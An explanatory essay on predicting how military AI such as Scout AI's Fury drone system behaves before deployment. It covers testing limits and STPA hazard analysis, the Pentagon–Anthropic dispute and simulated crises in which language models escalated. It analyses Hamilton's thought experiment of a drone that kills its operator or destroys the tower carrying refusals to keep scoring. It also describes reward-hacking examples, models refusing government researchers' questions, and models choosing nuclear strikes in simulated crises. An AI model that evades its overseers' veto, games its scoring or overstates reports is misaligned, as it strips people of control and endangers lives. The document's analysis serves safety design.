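# Predicting How AI in Military Hardware Will Behave Before It Is Deployed

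## What has to be predicted, and why evidence is scarce at first

Armed forces now buy drones, ground vehicles, boats and sensors in which an AI model steers the machine, picks out targets, or does both. Some are autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. A force usually has to decide whether to field such a system before it has any record of use, so the decision rests on a prediction of how it will behave. Engineers, testers and officers base that prediction on written scenarios, computer simulation, trials on test ranges, exercises and, eventually, combat. For a new product, most of these sources have yielded almost no evidence yet.

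Fury, a system from the Californian start-up Scout AI, was in that position in early 2026. Jacobs describes a closed test in central California in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. After someone entered a command phrase, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts) planned the mission and handed parts of it to models of around 10 billion parameters aboard a ground vehicle and several drones. Those smaller models issued commands to the driving and flight-control software. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which flew to an unarmed truck and detonated an explosive charge on impact. NextGen Defense reports that the company's footage shows another drone observing the strike and producing a report afterwards. According to OODA Loop, the work builds on existing language models,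 which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text, plans or commands in reply to input.

Accounts of the human role differ. Jacobs writes that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. In the press release that came with the film, Scout AI (2026) describes software that submits its plan to a commander for approval and runs under a human operator's supervision. Ten weeks later, announcing a $100 million funding round, Scout AI (2026) called what appears to be the same event a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". These descriptions can all be true, since a person may approve a plan, watch it unfold and never touch the controls. Fury would still count as an autonomous weapon with a human watching, because the definition in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems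 Guidebook* (2025) covers weapons that an operator can override. But neither announcement makes clear whether the supervisor could have stopped the drone in its last seconds, which a buyer would want to know.

One success shows the buyer that the parts work together. An order in ordinary language can pass through planning models into vehicle controls and end in an explosion at the right truck, which is a real result for a company founded in 2024. But one success doesn't establish a success rate. At the 95% confidence level that testers often use, one success in one attempt is compatible with a system that fails nineteen times in twenty, and Scout AI has not said in its announcements how many attempts it made. The company also chose the terrain, the target and the footage. Jacobs reports that the company expects the system to need at least another year before it is ready to deploy. Michael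 Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, supports military use of AI but points out how hard it is to verify such models when similar civilian ones sometimes fail at online shopping.

### Performance, failure and reaction

A buyer of Fury has three things to predict, and good evidence about one can be poor evidence about the others.

The obvious one is whether the system will do its task across its operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, targets, opponents and tasks for which the force intends to use it. An average goes some way here. If a drone hits in 90 of 100 representative attempts, a planner can send two. (This helps less than it seems to. Two drones running the same model in the same fog will probably fail together.)

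How the system will fail has to be predicted separately from how often, because equally frequent failures can do very different amounts of harm. A drone that loses sight of the truck and flies home wastes a battery charge, while one that attacks an ambulance instead kills people, but a table of hits and misses records both as misses. The Department of Defense therefore expects testers to characterise average and worst-case performance separately, potentially by different methods. Statistically designed trials may be suitable for measuring average performance. For worst-case performance, the department recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary and use each result to choose the next attempt.

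Predictions also have to cover how people will respond to the machine. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) notes that military users of automation have both trusted it blindly and rejected its advice outright, depending on how developers presented the system and what feedback it provided. Opponents will respond too. They can hide, paint, jam and build decoys, and *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the US Army's new concept of operations. Other armies will probably adopt the idea as well. Fury relies primarily on simple cameras rather than radar or lidar, according to New Atlas, so an opponent who wanted to fool it would know to target the cameras. The published accounts of the California test do not describe anyone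 trying to fool it.

### How a model learns, and what it meets later

Much of the difficulty comes from the way these models acquire their behaviour. Programmers write the procedure for ordinary software, but in machine learning, developers supply many examples and a process for correcting wrong outputs, and training produces a procedure from these. To train a model to recognise trucks, for example, developers feed it thousands of images that people have labelled "truck" or "not truck". When an output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model labels most of the images correctly, and the developers test it on images they held back from training.

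A good score on the held-back images is evidence that the model has learned something general about trucks and not merely memorised its examples. But those images usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so they share its gaps. It is also hard to check the procedure the model has learned by reading its parameters. The Department of Defense notes that a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no straightforward interpretation.

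Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A model that performed well can then perform badly even though the model itself hasn't changed. Browne and Bailey give two examples: a vision model trained mostly on desert images that then has to work in jungle, and a target recogniser that excels in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage.

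Armed forces look for such problems through two kinds of testing. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check whether the system meets its specification. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of ordinary military users in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. Success in developmental testing does not guarantee success in operational testing. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Safe and Effective* (2025), warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance. For example, a recogniser could find nearly every vehicle on the range and still be useless to a platoon because its alerts arrive too late to act on.

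The Pentagon usually rates a maturing technology by its technology readiness level, which captures little of this. The levels run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the actual system has been proven in its operational environment. Browne and Bailey argue that the scale suits hardware, which typically fails in predictable and repeatable ways. An AI model can reach level 7, where a prototype has been demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. A single field demonstration might not expose that weakness. The Fury strike used real hardware in what the company calls mission-relevant terrain, so it might well be rated near level 7.

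Browne and Bailey would add five criteria: alignment of the system's behaviour with commanders' intent and rules of engagement, confidence justified by test results, governance, data readiness, and the readiness of the human users. This seems a clear improvement as a checklist, but it does not solve the shortage of evidence. They write that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases before anyone can have statistical confidence in it, which is far more evidence than one filmed strike provides.

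### Why comprehensive testing breaks down

The Department of Defense goes further, and states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It gives five reasons:

- Model outputs are inherently unpredictable in practice.
- Models are sensitive to small changes in input.
- Some models are complex and opaque.
- The parameter spaces have a very large number of dimensions.
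- Outputs depend in complex ways on the training data.

On top of these, developers change the configuration of the system quickly, so testers may be evaluating a version that no longer exists.

Nobody ever tested an older weapon such as a howitzer under every combination of conditions. Ten conditions, such as wind, temperature and range, with five settings each give almost ten million combinations. Testers pick a small, well-spread selection, fire at those settings and interpolate between them. This works because physical behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and testers can use physics to identify the exceptions. For example, they know to test near Mach 1, the speed of sound, because the behaviour of aircraft and shells can change abruptly there.

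According to the Department of Defense, no theory predicts where the behaviour of most machine learning systems will change abruptly, as an aircraft's does near Mach 1. Unacceptable behaviour can occur intermittently anywhere in the range of conditions, including between two test points that both gave good results. Testers who interpolate between such points will tend to overestimate how predictable the system is. Repeating a test may not help either. If a tiny difference in the input can change the output, a team that sees a drone turn towards the wrong vehicle may never reproduce the fault, because no two flights produce exactly the same images.

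Testers have long dealt with more combinations of conditions than they could test. The decisive problem with AI is that they can no longer justify inferring how a system will behave in untested conditions from how it behaved in tested ones.

Testing is still useful. The Department of Defense recommends automated searches for inputs that cause failures and, for some trained models, mathematical methods that put a bound on the worst error. The search tools require an accredited simulated environment, which a new product may well lack. The guidance also has a gap that affects Fury. The 2025 edition describes the testing of generative AI, which includes language models, as still in its infancy and leaves the emerging problems largely to later releases. Users often give generative models tasks that the models weren't explicitly trained for, so testers may have to find out which tasks a model does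 reliably, as well as how well it does the one in the contract.

### Why there is so little to go on

Early in a product's life there are few prototypes to test, and every live strike uses up a drone, an explosive charge and often a target. Dangerous trials also need closed ranges. Secrecy keeps results from people who could learn from them. OODA Loop relays, for example, that one company asked visiting TechCrunch reporters not to name the military base where it trains its models. Combat data is scarce because wars are rare and forces cannot start them for testing. Opponents have not seen the product yet, so there is no evidence of how they will react to it.

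Test failures can be less dangerous when there is no crew on board. CNAS points out that failed tests of uncrewed and crewed systems pose different risks to human life, and recommends that test safety policies take account of this. If nobody is below, a crash that would halt a crewed programme for months could be treated as an ordinary test result.

Evidence about a system becomes outdated when its software changes. Testers then have to repeat earlier tests whose results they know, which is called regression testing. With a learned model, they also have to search again for worst cases as well as check average performance. In February, Scout AI called its planning software Fury Orchestrator. In April, it listed an orchestrator called Ox among its achievements. Ox may be new software or just a new name. A buyer would need to find out which, because the February strike is evidence only about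 the version used then.

Evidence may also come from the wrong task. Scout AI intends Fury for logistical support first and autonomous weapons soon after, according to OODA Loop. Months of hauling supplies would provide plenty of evidence about driving and radio links but almost none about target selection.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time widespread use has revealed the effects, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. A weapon becomes entrenched as militaries sign contracts, train crews and develop tactics that depend on it.

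Collingridge's dilemma is probably milder for a faulty recogniser than for a faulty airframe, because a developer can send a corrected model to every drone in a fleet overnight. But the corrected model is a new version that has to be tested again, and some faults come from design choices that no update can fix, such as relying on cameras in a place with a lot of fog. CNAS likewise says that errors are cheapest to catch and fix early in development. Weak early evidence is worth taking seriously mainly because it arrives while the design can still change.

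### Which evidence comes first

The available sources line up roughly by date, and the ones that arrive earliest tend to resemble real use the least.

| Source | What it requires | How closely it resembles use |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A description of the system and its task | Least: people reason about behaviour and observe none |
| Simulation | A version of the control software and a virtual world | As closely as the virtual world matches the real one |
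| Recorded data | A trained model and stored sensor readings | Real inputs, but the model's outputs affect nothing |
| Live trial | A prototype and a test range | Real hardware, with staged targets |
| Exercise | Enough working units for soldiers to use | Real users, with colleagues playing the enemy |
| Combat | A fielded system and a war | Actual use, against one opponent in one place |

The order is not strict. Recordings from older sensors may exist before anyone has built a simulator, and which of the two is more realistic depends on the question. Recorded video shows real mud and shadows, but it keeps showing what the original aircraft saw even if the drone being tested turns left. A simulator changes the view when the drone turns, but its developers have to guess what the mud would look like.

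Stanciuc (2026), in *UK defence startup Agon raises $70M to simulate the battlefield*, reports that the London company Agon raised $70 million at a $450 million valuation to build AI models that test drones and other military robots in virtual environments. The funding suggests that investors expect demand for simulation, but it does not show that the simulations are accurate. A simulator that nobody has checked against live results mostly reproduces its builders' assumptions, which is one reason to favour the common, validated tools that CNAS wants the Pentagon to supply to testers and contractors.

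It can also be hard to tell what exactly succeeded in a live trial. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target, but relied on a human-drawn map. This tested the drone and the map together, so a buyer who plans to use the drone where no one has had time to draw a map learns less from the trial than the headline suggests.

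Military exercises test AI products with the soldiers who would use them. Developments Today's *A Defense AI Startup Moves From Pitch to Field Training* reports that the US Army's 1st Cavalry Division is using technology from 20 autonomy companies, including Scout AI, in its regular training cycle at Fort Hood in Texas, and that products that prove themselves could accompany the unit on deployment in 2027. Soldiers who use the products for weeks while doing their other work should expose faults that a company's own engineers would avoid without noticing. However, the soldiers playing the enemy will fight the way their own army thinks the enemy fights.

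Scenarios come before all of this because they don't need a working product. Suppose an officer had written this one before anyone built Fury. The drone has identified its target truck when the radio link drops. A second truck of the same colour parks beside the first, and the commander, now out of contact, cancels the strike. What does the drone do? Engineers can work out the answer from the design, or discover that the design doesn't cover the case, and at that stage they may be able to fix the problem by adding a paragraph to the specification. The scenario is plausible, since Scout AI advertises its software as able to work with degraded communications. Once there is a prototype, testers can also run the scenario on a range by cutting the link and observing what the drone does.

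A scenario can include an opponent's reaction before any opponent has seen the product, which no live trial at that stage can do. Its weakness is that its author decides how the machine behaves as well as how the world does. A scenario also doesn't produce a probability, and an impossible sequence of events can look as convincing on paper as a likely one.

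## The drone that attacked its operator in a thought experiment

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a scenario to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, and much of the press took it for a real event. *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*, in The War Zone, reprints the Society's account of his talk. In the scenario, a drone was sent to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each attack. The drone had been trained with points for destroying the sites. The operator sometimes refused an attack, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the refusals.

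Hamilton used the past tense and said "we were training it in simulation", so people understandably believed him. The Guardian reported the story on 1 June and outlets around the world followed, as Wood recounts in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023). The next day the Society published a correction. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and didn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had conducted any such simulation. Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), found no evidence for the original version, but could not check every simulation the Air Force or its partners may have run, or find out who first came up with the idea.

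The drone therefore has no record, even a simulated one, and the story is worth only as much as the reasoning in it.

### The reasoning, premise by premise

The story assumes reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model acts in a simulator, software scores the results, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Written out, the argument has four premises, the last of which Hamilton left unstated:

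1. The drone gets points for destroying missile sites and none for obeying a refusal.
2. Refusals therefore lower its score.
3. The drone is able to attack the operator or the communications link.
4. With the operator or the link gone, the drone can still attack missile sites and collect points.

Conclusion: training for the highest score can produce a drone that attacks its operator or the link.

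Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mission has ten missile sites worth one point each and the operator refuses three attacks in ten. A drone that obeys scores seven points on average, and one that kills the operator first scores ten, minus any penalty. With a penalty of two points, killing the operator still scores higher than obeying, at eight points, but with a penalty of five it scores only five. Destroying the tower carries no penalty, so it brings the score back to ten, ignoring the missile and the time the drone spends on it. In general, removing the veto raises the score whenever the penalty is smaller than the points the drone would lose to the operator's refusals.

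Premise 1 describes a badly chosen score, which is a familiar fault. In *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), Paul Scharre of CNAS told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learning often leads to surprising behaviour, but rarely because the model has understood its situation and turned on its controller. More often, the model has followed its directions literally or exploited the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Destroying the tower would be the same sort of fault and would not require hostility towards the operator.

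Developers could instead award points only for attacks that the operator approved. Destroying the tower would then stop the drone from earning points as well as stopping the operator's refusals. This is better, but it rewards whatever produces approvals. If the drone also writes the target reports, training might favour reports that overstate how certain the identification is, which would be much harder to notice than an attack on a tower.

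Even where the arithmetic favours attacking the tower, training has to come across the trick. The simulator has to contain a tower that the drone can destroy, and the refusals have to stop when it does. Engineers who want to teach a drone to hunt missile sites could simply generate refusals at random, with nobody at the other end to attack. (A planner built on a language model, like Fury's, might not need to discover the trick by trial, since its training text already describes what communication towers do.)

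Premise 3 depends on which commands the designers connect to the model. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. Models trained by reinforcement learning first flew it in July 2023, two months after Hamilton's talk. Those models controlled the roll rate, the throttle and how hard the aircraft pulled in a turn or climb. They had no command for releasing a weapon, and a remote pilot could disable them at any time. An armed drone whose model chooses targets and fires at them would meet the premise much more easily.

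A model that only steers can still break a radio link by flying behind a hill. If the scoring allows attacks once the link is lost, routes behind hills will score well, and testers may mistake them for sensible use of cover against enemy radar. This version of the failure seems more likely than the one in which the drone destroys the tower.

Premise 4 is the weakest. The operator in Hamilton's story gave the final yes or no. If the drone needs a yes before it can fire, it gains nothing by killing the operator. The story works only if silence counts as permission or if the drone can fire without permission, in which case the operator never had real control. Killing the operator is also an attack that nobody approved. The War Zone raised similar doubts and asked why designers would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces when they could block such attacks outright, for example by geofencing,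 where software enforces a boundary on the map.

The story shows that a drone could attack its own communications if developers gave it points for unapproved kills, let the model fire at friendly positions, treated silence as consent and put no independent lock on the weapon. A buyer can check the design for each of these choices. The story doesn't show how likely developers are to make all four, or how often the resulting drone would misbehave.

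Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the events could have happened as Hamilton described, and that the Pentagon's review process would have caught such a fault. He and Hamilton disagree less than they seem to, because Hamilton's "plausible" was about what a badly designed scoring system encourages, while Shanahan was talking about whether the drone would pass review. But reviewers are more likely to catch a fault that someone has already described to them. Horowitz, who was still at the Pentagon in 2023, defended the thought experiment on roughly those grounds, as a way to think through safety problems before a simulation exists.

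### A hazard analysis of the example drone

Hamilton's story follows one path to harm. In a hazard analysis, engineers search systematically for the ways a system could cause harm before any has occurred. Traditional methods divide a system into components, ask how each could fail and combine the answers. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that this misses accidents in which every component does what its designers intended. In one of their cases, a US Navy pilot carrying out a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Nothing was broken, but an antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software selected a live missile in a better position and fired that instead.

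Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts ask who or what can give each command, what information it is based on, and when it would be dangerous. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out the method in four steps.

Applying them to Hamilton's drone requires a more definite design. In this example, the drone flies to a search area, where a recogniser picks out missile sites in its camera images. Machine-learned software plans each attack, and an operator approves or refuses it by radio. The drone also has runtime assurance, a separate, simpler monitor that takes over or stops the drone when it leaves set limits.

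Step one is to list the losses the force wants to avoid, and then the hazards that could lead to them. For the example drone, the losses are deaths among friendly forces, deaths among civilians, loss of the drone, and a missile site that survives to shoot down the aircraft that follow. A hazard, in the definition that the Finnish research centre VTT uses, is a state of the system that comes before a loss and that its designers can eliminate or control. An enemy missile battery is therefore not a hazard in this sense, however dangerous it is. The drone's hazards include:

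- It releases a weapon at something the operator has not approved.
- It stays armed when nobody can stop it.
- It leaves its permitted area.
- It fails to attack an approved site in time.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the drone must not release a weapon at anything the operator has not approved".

In step two, analysts draw the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The operator can approve, refuse or abort. The learned software can steer, arm the weapon or release it, and the monitor can take over. The feedback consists of images, target labels, position and weapon status. Each controller also has a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls. If that picture is wrong, a sensible rule can cause an accident. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during descent. The vibration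 set off the touchdown signal, so the computer registered a landing and shut off the thrusters in mid-air.

Step three is to find the unsafe control actions. For every command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, and to stop it too soon or keep it on too long. Six results for the example drone are:

| Command | What goes wrong | When it is unsafe |
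|---|---|---|
| Operator: abort | Too late | The weapon has already left the drone |
| Operator: abort | Not given | A bus has stopped beside the missile launcher |
| Operator: approve | Wrong order | The drone has switched targets since it sent the picture |
| Learned software: release | Given | The target is the operator's station or the communication tower |
| Learned software: arm | Kept on too long | The link has dropped and the drone is flying home |
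| Monitor: take over | Stopped too soon | The drone is still heading out of its permitted area |

Hamilton's scene takes up the fourth row. The others would make poor headlines, but they could also end in deaths or a lost drone.

Step four is to work out causal scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. For the late abort, suppose the drone approaches its target at 150 metres a second, the video reaches the operator two seconds late, the operator needs three seconds to react, and the command takes another second to arrive. The drone covers 900 metres in those six seconds. If a bus pulls up when the drone is within 900 metres of its release point, the abort will come too late, even though the operator, the radio and the drone have all worked properly. The abort could also be late because the screen wrongly shows the drone as still waiting for approval, or because the rules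 require the operator to phone a superior first.

An attack on the tower has at least two possible causes. The drone's scoring may be badly designed, as in Hamilton's story, or its recogniser may mistake the communication tower for an air-defence radar because both carry antennas.

Analysts then turn the causes into design requirements:

- The weapon rack accepts a release command only with an approval that names the target and expires after a few seconds.
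- Software outside the learned model blocks attacks on listed friendly positions, whatever the model's output.
- When the link drops, the drone disarms and flies a preset route home.
- The operator's screen shows the age of the picture and the point after which an abort will come too late.

The block on friendly positions protects the tower from both a planner with bad scoring and a recogniser that misidentifies targets, so designers don't have to settle which failure is more likely. However, the link-loss rule lets an enemy with a jammer disarm the drone, which makes the missile site more likely to survive. STPA exposes this conflict between two losses but doesn't resolve it, and a force that expects heavy jamming may reasonably choose differently from one that expects to fly near its own troops.

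Engineers have used STPA in this way for systems with learned controllers. Hobbs et al. (2022) applied it to an uncrewed wingman with a neural-network autopilot to identify the safety constraints for a monitor that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence.

### The method on a real aircraft

Bowers and Thomas applied STPA to the XQ-58A before its July 2023 flights, after the usual airworthiness and safety reviews. The drone already had three layers of protection: mechanisms in the aircraft, limits in the AI software, and test procedures for the people involved. They treated the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether those protections would be enough, so they didn't have to guess why or how it might misbehave.

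They found several gaps. Command limiters kept each of the AI's commands within bounds, but did not prevent two acceptable commands from being dangerous together, or a series of them from making the aircraft swing more and more widely. The aircraft would disable the AI if it broke set altitude or speed limits, but testers could not easily change those limits, so they had to fly to the real ones to test the mechanism. The remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the AI was flying, and a status display reading "autonomy mode" did not always mean that it was. Confusion over who was in control could have been catastrophic, according to the abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. The scripted manoeuvre meant to hand the aircraft safely back to a human also introduced new risks.

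The Department of Defense puts the total at 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. None of the published findings resembles Hamilton's story. The three sessions took eleven days, including training. Changing the aircraft would often have been better than changing the procedures, but the design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas call some of the remedies "band-aids" and recommend doing the analysis during design.

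This is good evidence that STPA can find real faults after standard reviews have missed them. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than the alternatives, because a second careful search of any kind might have found some of the 50. The count also doesn't measure how many issues the team missed. Thomas also helped write the handbook, which claims that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more. The Department of Defense is more cautious, warning that results can vary widely with the analysts' expertise and that STPA doesn't directly produce probabilities.

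### Assuming the drone has failed

STPA covers only what analysts put in the diagram. A premortem is a looser exercise that can pick up some of what they left out. Planners assume the project has already failed and work backwards to explain why.

For the example drone, the organiser might announce that the force grounded the whole fleet a year after buying it, and ask everyone to write down the reason before anyone speaks. One officer writes that the drones wasted their missiles on inflatable decoys. Tracing the causes back shows that the recogniser was never trained on those decoys because nobody had bought any, and nobody had bought any because the test budget covered only real vehicles. Someone can change that budget now. An engineer writes that a software update deleted the list of friendly positions, which would defeat one of the design requirements above without anyone noticing. A junior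 engineer can probably raise this more easily in a premortem than in an ordinary meeting, because the organiser has asked for reasons and nobody has to argue that the project will fail.

In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) use the technique on a larger scale and call the result "a premortem of sorts". Their story is set in 2040, when the US military has largely failed to make use of AI. Officers distrust the technology, old contracts restrict how training data can be shared, and battlefield networks are too slow. In one scene, a marine sneaks up on an automated sentry with a tortoise shell in front of his face. The sentry classifies him as an endangered species and signals all the other sentries to stand down. The scene is a joke, but soldiers might well find a flaw in a recogniser that way. A control diagram of the sentry probably wouldn't show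 the contracts or the distrust.

A premortem has no equivalent of STPA's four questions, so nothing prompts planners to cover the causes that didn't occur to them.

### Whether fiction crowds out ordinary faults

The failures people imagine may owe much to films. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bareis and Bächle argue that science fiction shapes how people imagine these weapons, and that military planners also use fiction deliberately, as when red teams write about possible futures to inform decisions. In their view, the emphasis on imagined intelligent weapons draws attention away from "stupid" ones, such as rifles and cheap mass-produced drones. Their complaint is about weapons in general, but it also applies to a single programme, where time spent on a murderous drone leaves less for problems such as video delay.

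The reaction to Hamilton's talk supports them. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the story first reminded her why the military tests in simulation, then made her worry that science-fiction fears were overshadowing it. The Air Force's magazine made a similar point in a later interview with Hamilton. In *At Altitude*, Eddins writes that portrayals of AI as violent or tyrannical contribute to preconceptions about its military use. Wood adds that public outcry over hypothetical faults gives developers a reason to hide real ones.

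A structured method such as STPA puts ordinary faults on the list whether or not anyone finds them interesting. The example drone has seven commands, and the analysts ask four questions about each, so they have 28 entries to work through. Hamilton's scene is one of them. Some of the others will turn out to be harmless, but the team has to examine them all, including the late abort.

This answers the objection for faults in how people and software command the drone, but less convincingly for faults that depend on an unusual circumstance. Wood recalls that in February 2007 six F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications at once. An STPA team would have asked what happens when navigation fails, but might never have thought of the date line as a cause.

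## Missile-defence questions and simulated crises as tests of language models

Hamilton's drone existed only in a talk, but American forces already had Claude, Anthropic's language model, in their classified systems by 2025, and they went on to use it during the 2026 war with Iran. In 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, began asking Anthropic about hypothetical attacks. The company's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Michael wanted to know what Anthropic would do if the ban on autonomous weapons got in the way of responding to an attack.

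### The missile question

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an exchange in early December 2025 about a hypothetical attack on the United States with hypersonic missiles (faster than five times the speed of sound). The question was whether Anthropic would refuse to let Claude help stop the missiles because of its rule on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Anthropic calls this "patently false" and says that every version of the contract it proposed would have allowed missile defence.

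In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official says the conversation took place in January 2026 and concerned a hypothetical attack with an intercontinental ballistic missile. According to the official, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. The newspaper treats this as the same meeting that Albergotti had already reported, so one of the dates is probably wrong.

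Michael later told the story himself on a podcast. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his version, in which the country has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said Anthropic offered an exception for that case and another for a drone swarm. This fits Anthropic's denial better than it fits the anonymous officials' story, although Amodei may have given a poor first answer that the company later improved.

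By then Michael was objecting to exceptions as such. "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for, he said. Written out, with a third premise that the missile scenario implies, his argument is:

1. An exception covers only the uses that someone has thought to describe.
2. Over twenty years, the military will find uses that nobody has described.
3. Some of these will come up when there is no time to negotiate.

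Conclusion: the contract should permit every lawful use.

This argument about contracts is hard to fault, because lists of scenarios always leave things out, as the F-22 pilots discovered at the date line. But premise 2 also creates a problem for Michael, because nobody can test the model in advance for uses that nobody can describe. A contract that permits everything moves the decision from the company to the Pentagon without giving the Pentagon any more evidence. Michael says the military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy according to the risk, so much would depend on how good those procedures are.

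In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argues that today's most capable AI models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. He accepts that such weapons may prove critical to national defence. He says the Pentagon didn't accept Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

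Unlike Michael's argument, this one is about how the model performs, so testing could in principle settle it. Anthropic knows its own models well and risked a $200 million contract by criticizing them, though the Philadelphia Inquirer suggests that the stance could also help it recruit idealistic engineers. But the statement contains no failure rate, and Amodei doesn't say how reliable a model would need to be.

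Whether a model is reliable enough for missile defence depends on the alternative. If, to use invented numbers, a model stopped six missiles in ten and a human operator with 90 seconds to act stopped two, a force would probably use the model. But it should not let a model that is right six times in ten choose targets in a town. Anthropic's willingness to allow missile defence suggests that it accepts something like this. If so, the two sides more or less agreed about the scenario in their dispute.

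The Pentagon and Anthropic may also have meant different things by "autonomous", as Nolan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*. Amodei is talking about weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. A laser that an officer is ready to switch off would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's broader definition, but perhaps not under Anthropic's.

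In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, allowing the department to keep the company's products out of defence contracts. A California court struck down one designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one in September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

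### What the contract would permit and what the model would do

The premise of the missile question, as Albergotti reports it, is that Anthropic's models could thwart the attack. The answer can therefore show what the company would permit, but not whether Claude would succeed in intercepting a missile.

To find that out, testers would have to give Claude the task. They would feed it radar tracks, put decoys among the missiles, add a satellite or an airliner it should leave alone, and time its answers. None of the reports mentions such a test or makes clear what Claude's job would be. It might pick out the warhead from the decoys or only summarise the situation for an officer, and these jobs would need very different tests.

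Michael also chose scenarios in which autonomy is easy to defend. He argued that an automatic response to the missile would be low risk because it happens in space and the target is coming at you. In another example, a laser shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and he asked who could oppose that. Few people would oppose it as he describes it, but an engineer doing a hazard analysis would ask when firing the laser is unsafe, and would soon think of one of the base's own drones returning with a failed radio. A tester learns more from that case than from Michael's example.

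According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, a problem that Anthropic later resolved, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Those refusals are weak evidence of how often a corrected version would refuse to help with missile defence, which is a different task and one that Anthropic says it allows. The court only had to decide whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, which is a much less demanding standard than a tester should set.

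### Three experiments with invented crises

Other researchers have put language models into invented crises and recorded what the models chose, which at least produces some behaviour to count.

The first of these experiments used models that are now outdated, but later work builds on its design. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model play eight fictional countries at once for 14 turns, each representing one day. Every turn, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear attack, and a second language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (one quiet, one with an invasion, one with a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 runs.

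The researchers scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with posturing at 4. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated as the runs went on. In the quiet scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict these jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear weapon. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat launched one in one or two actions per thousand, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training did in about 70 per thousand.

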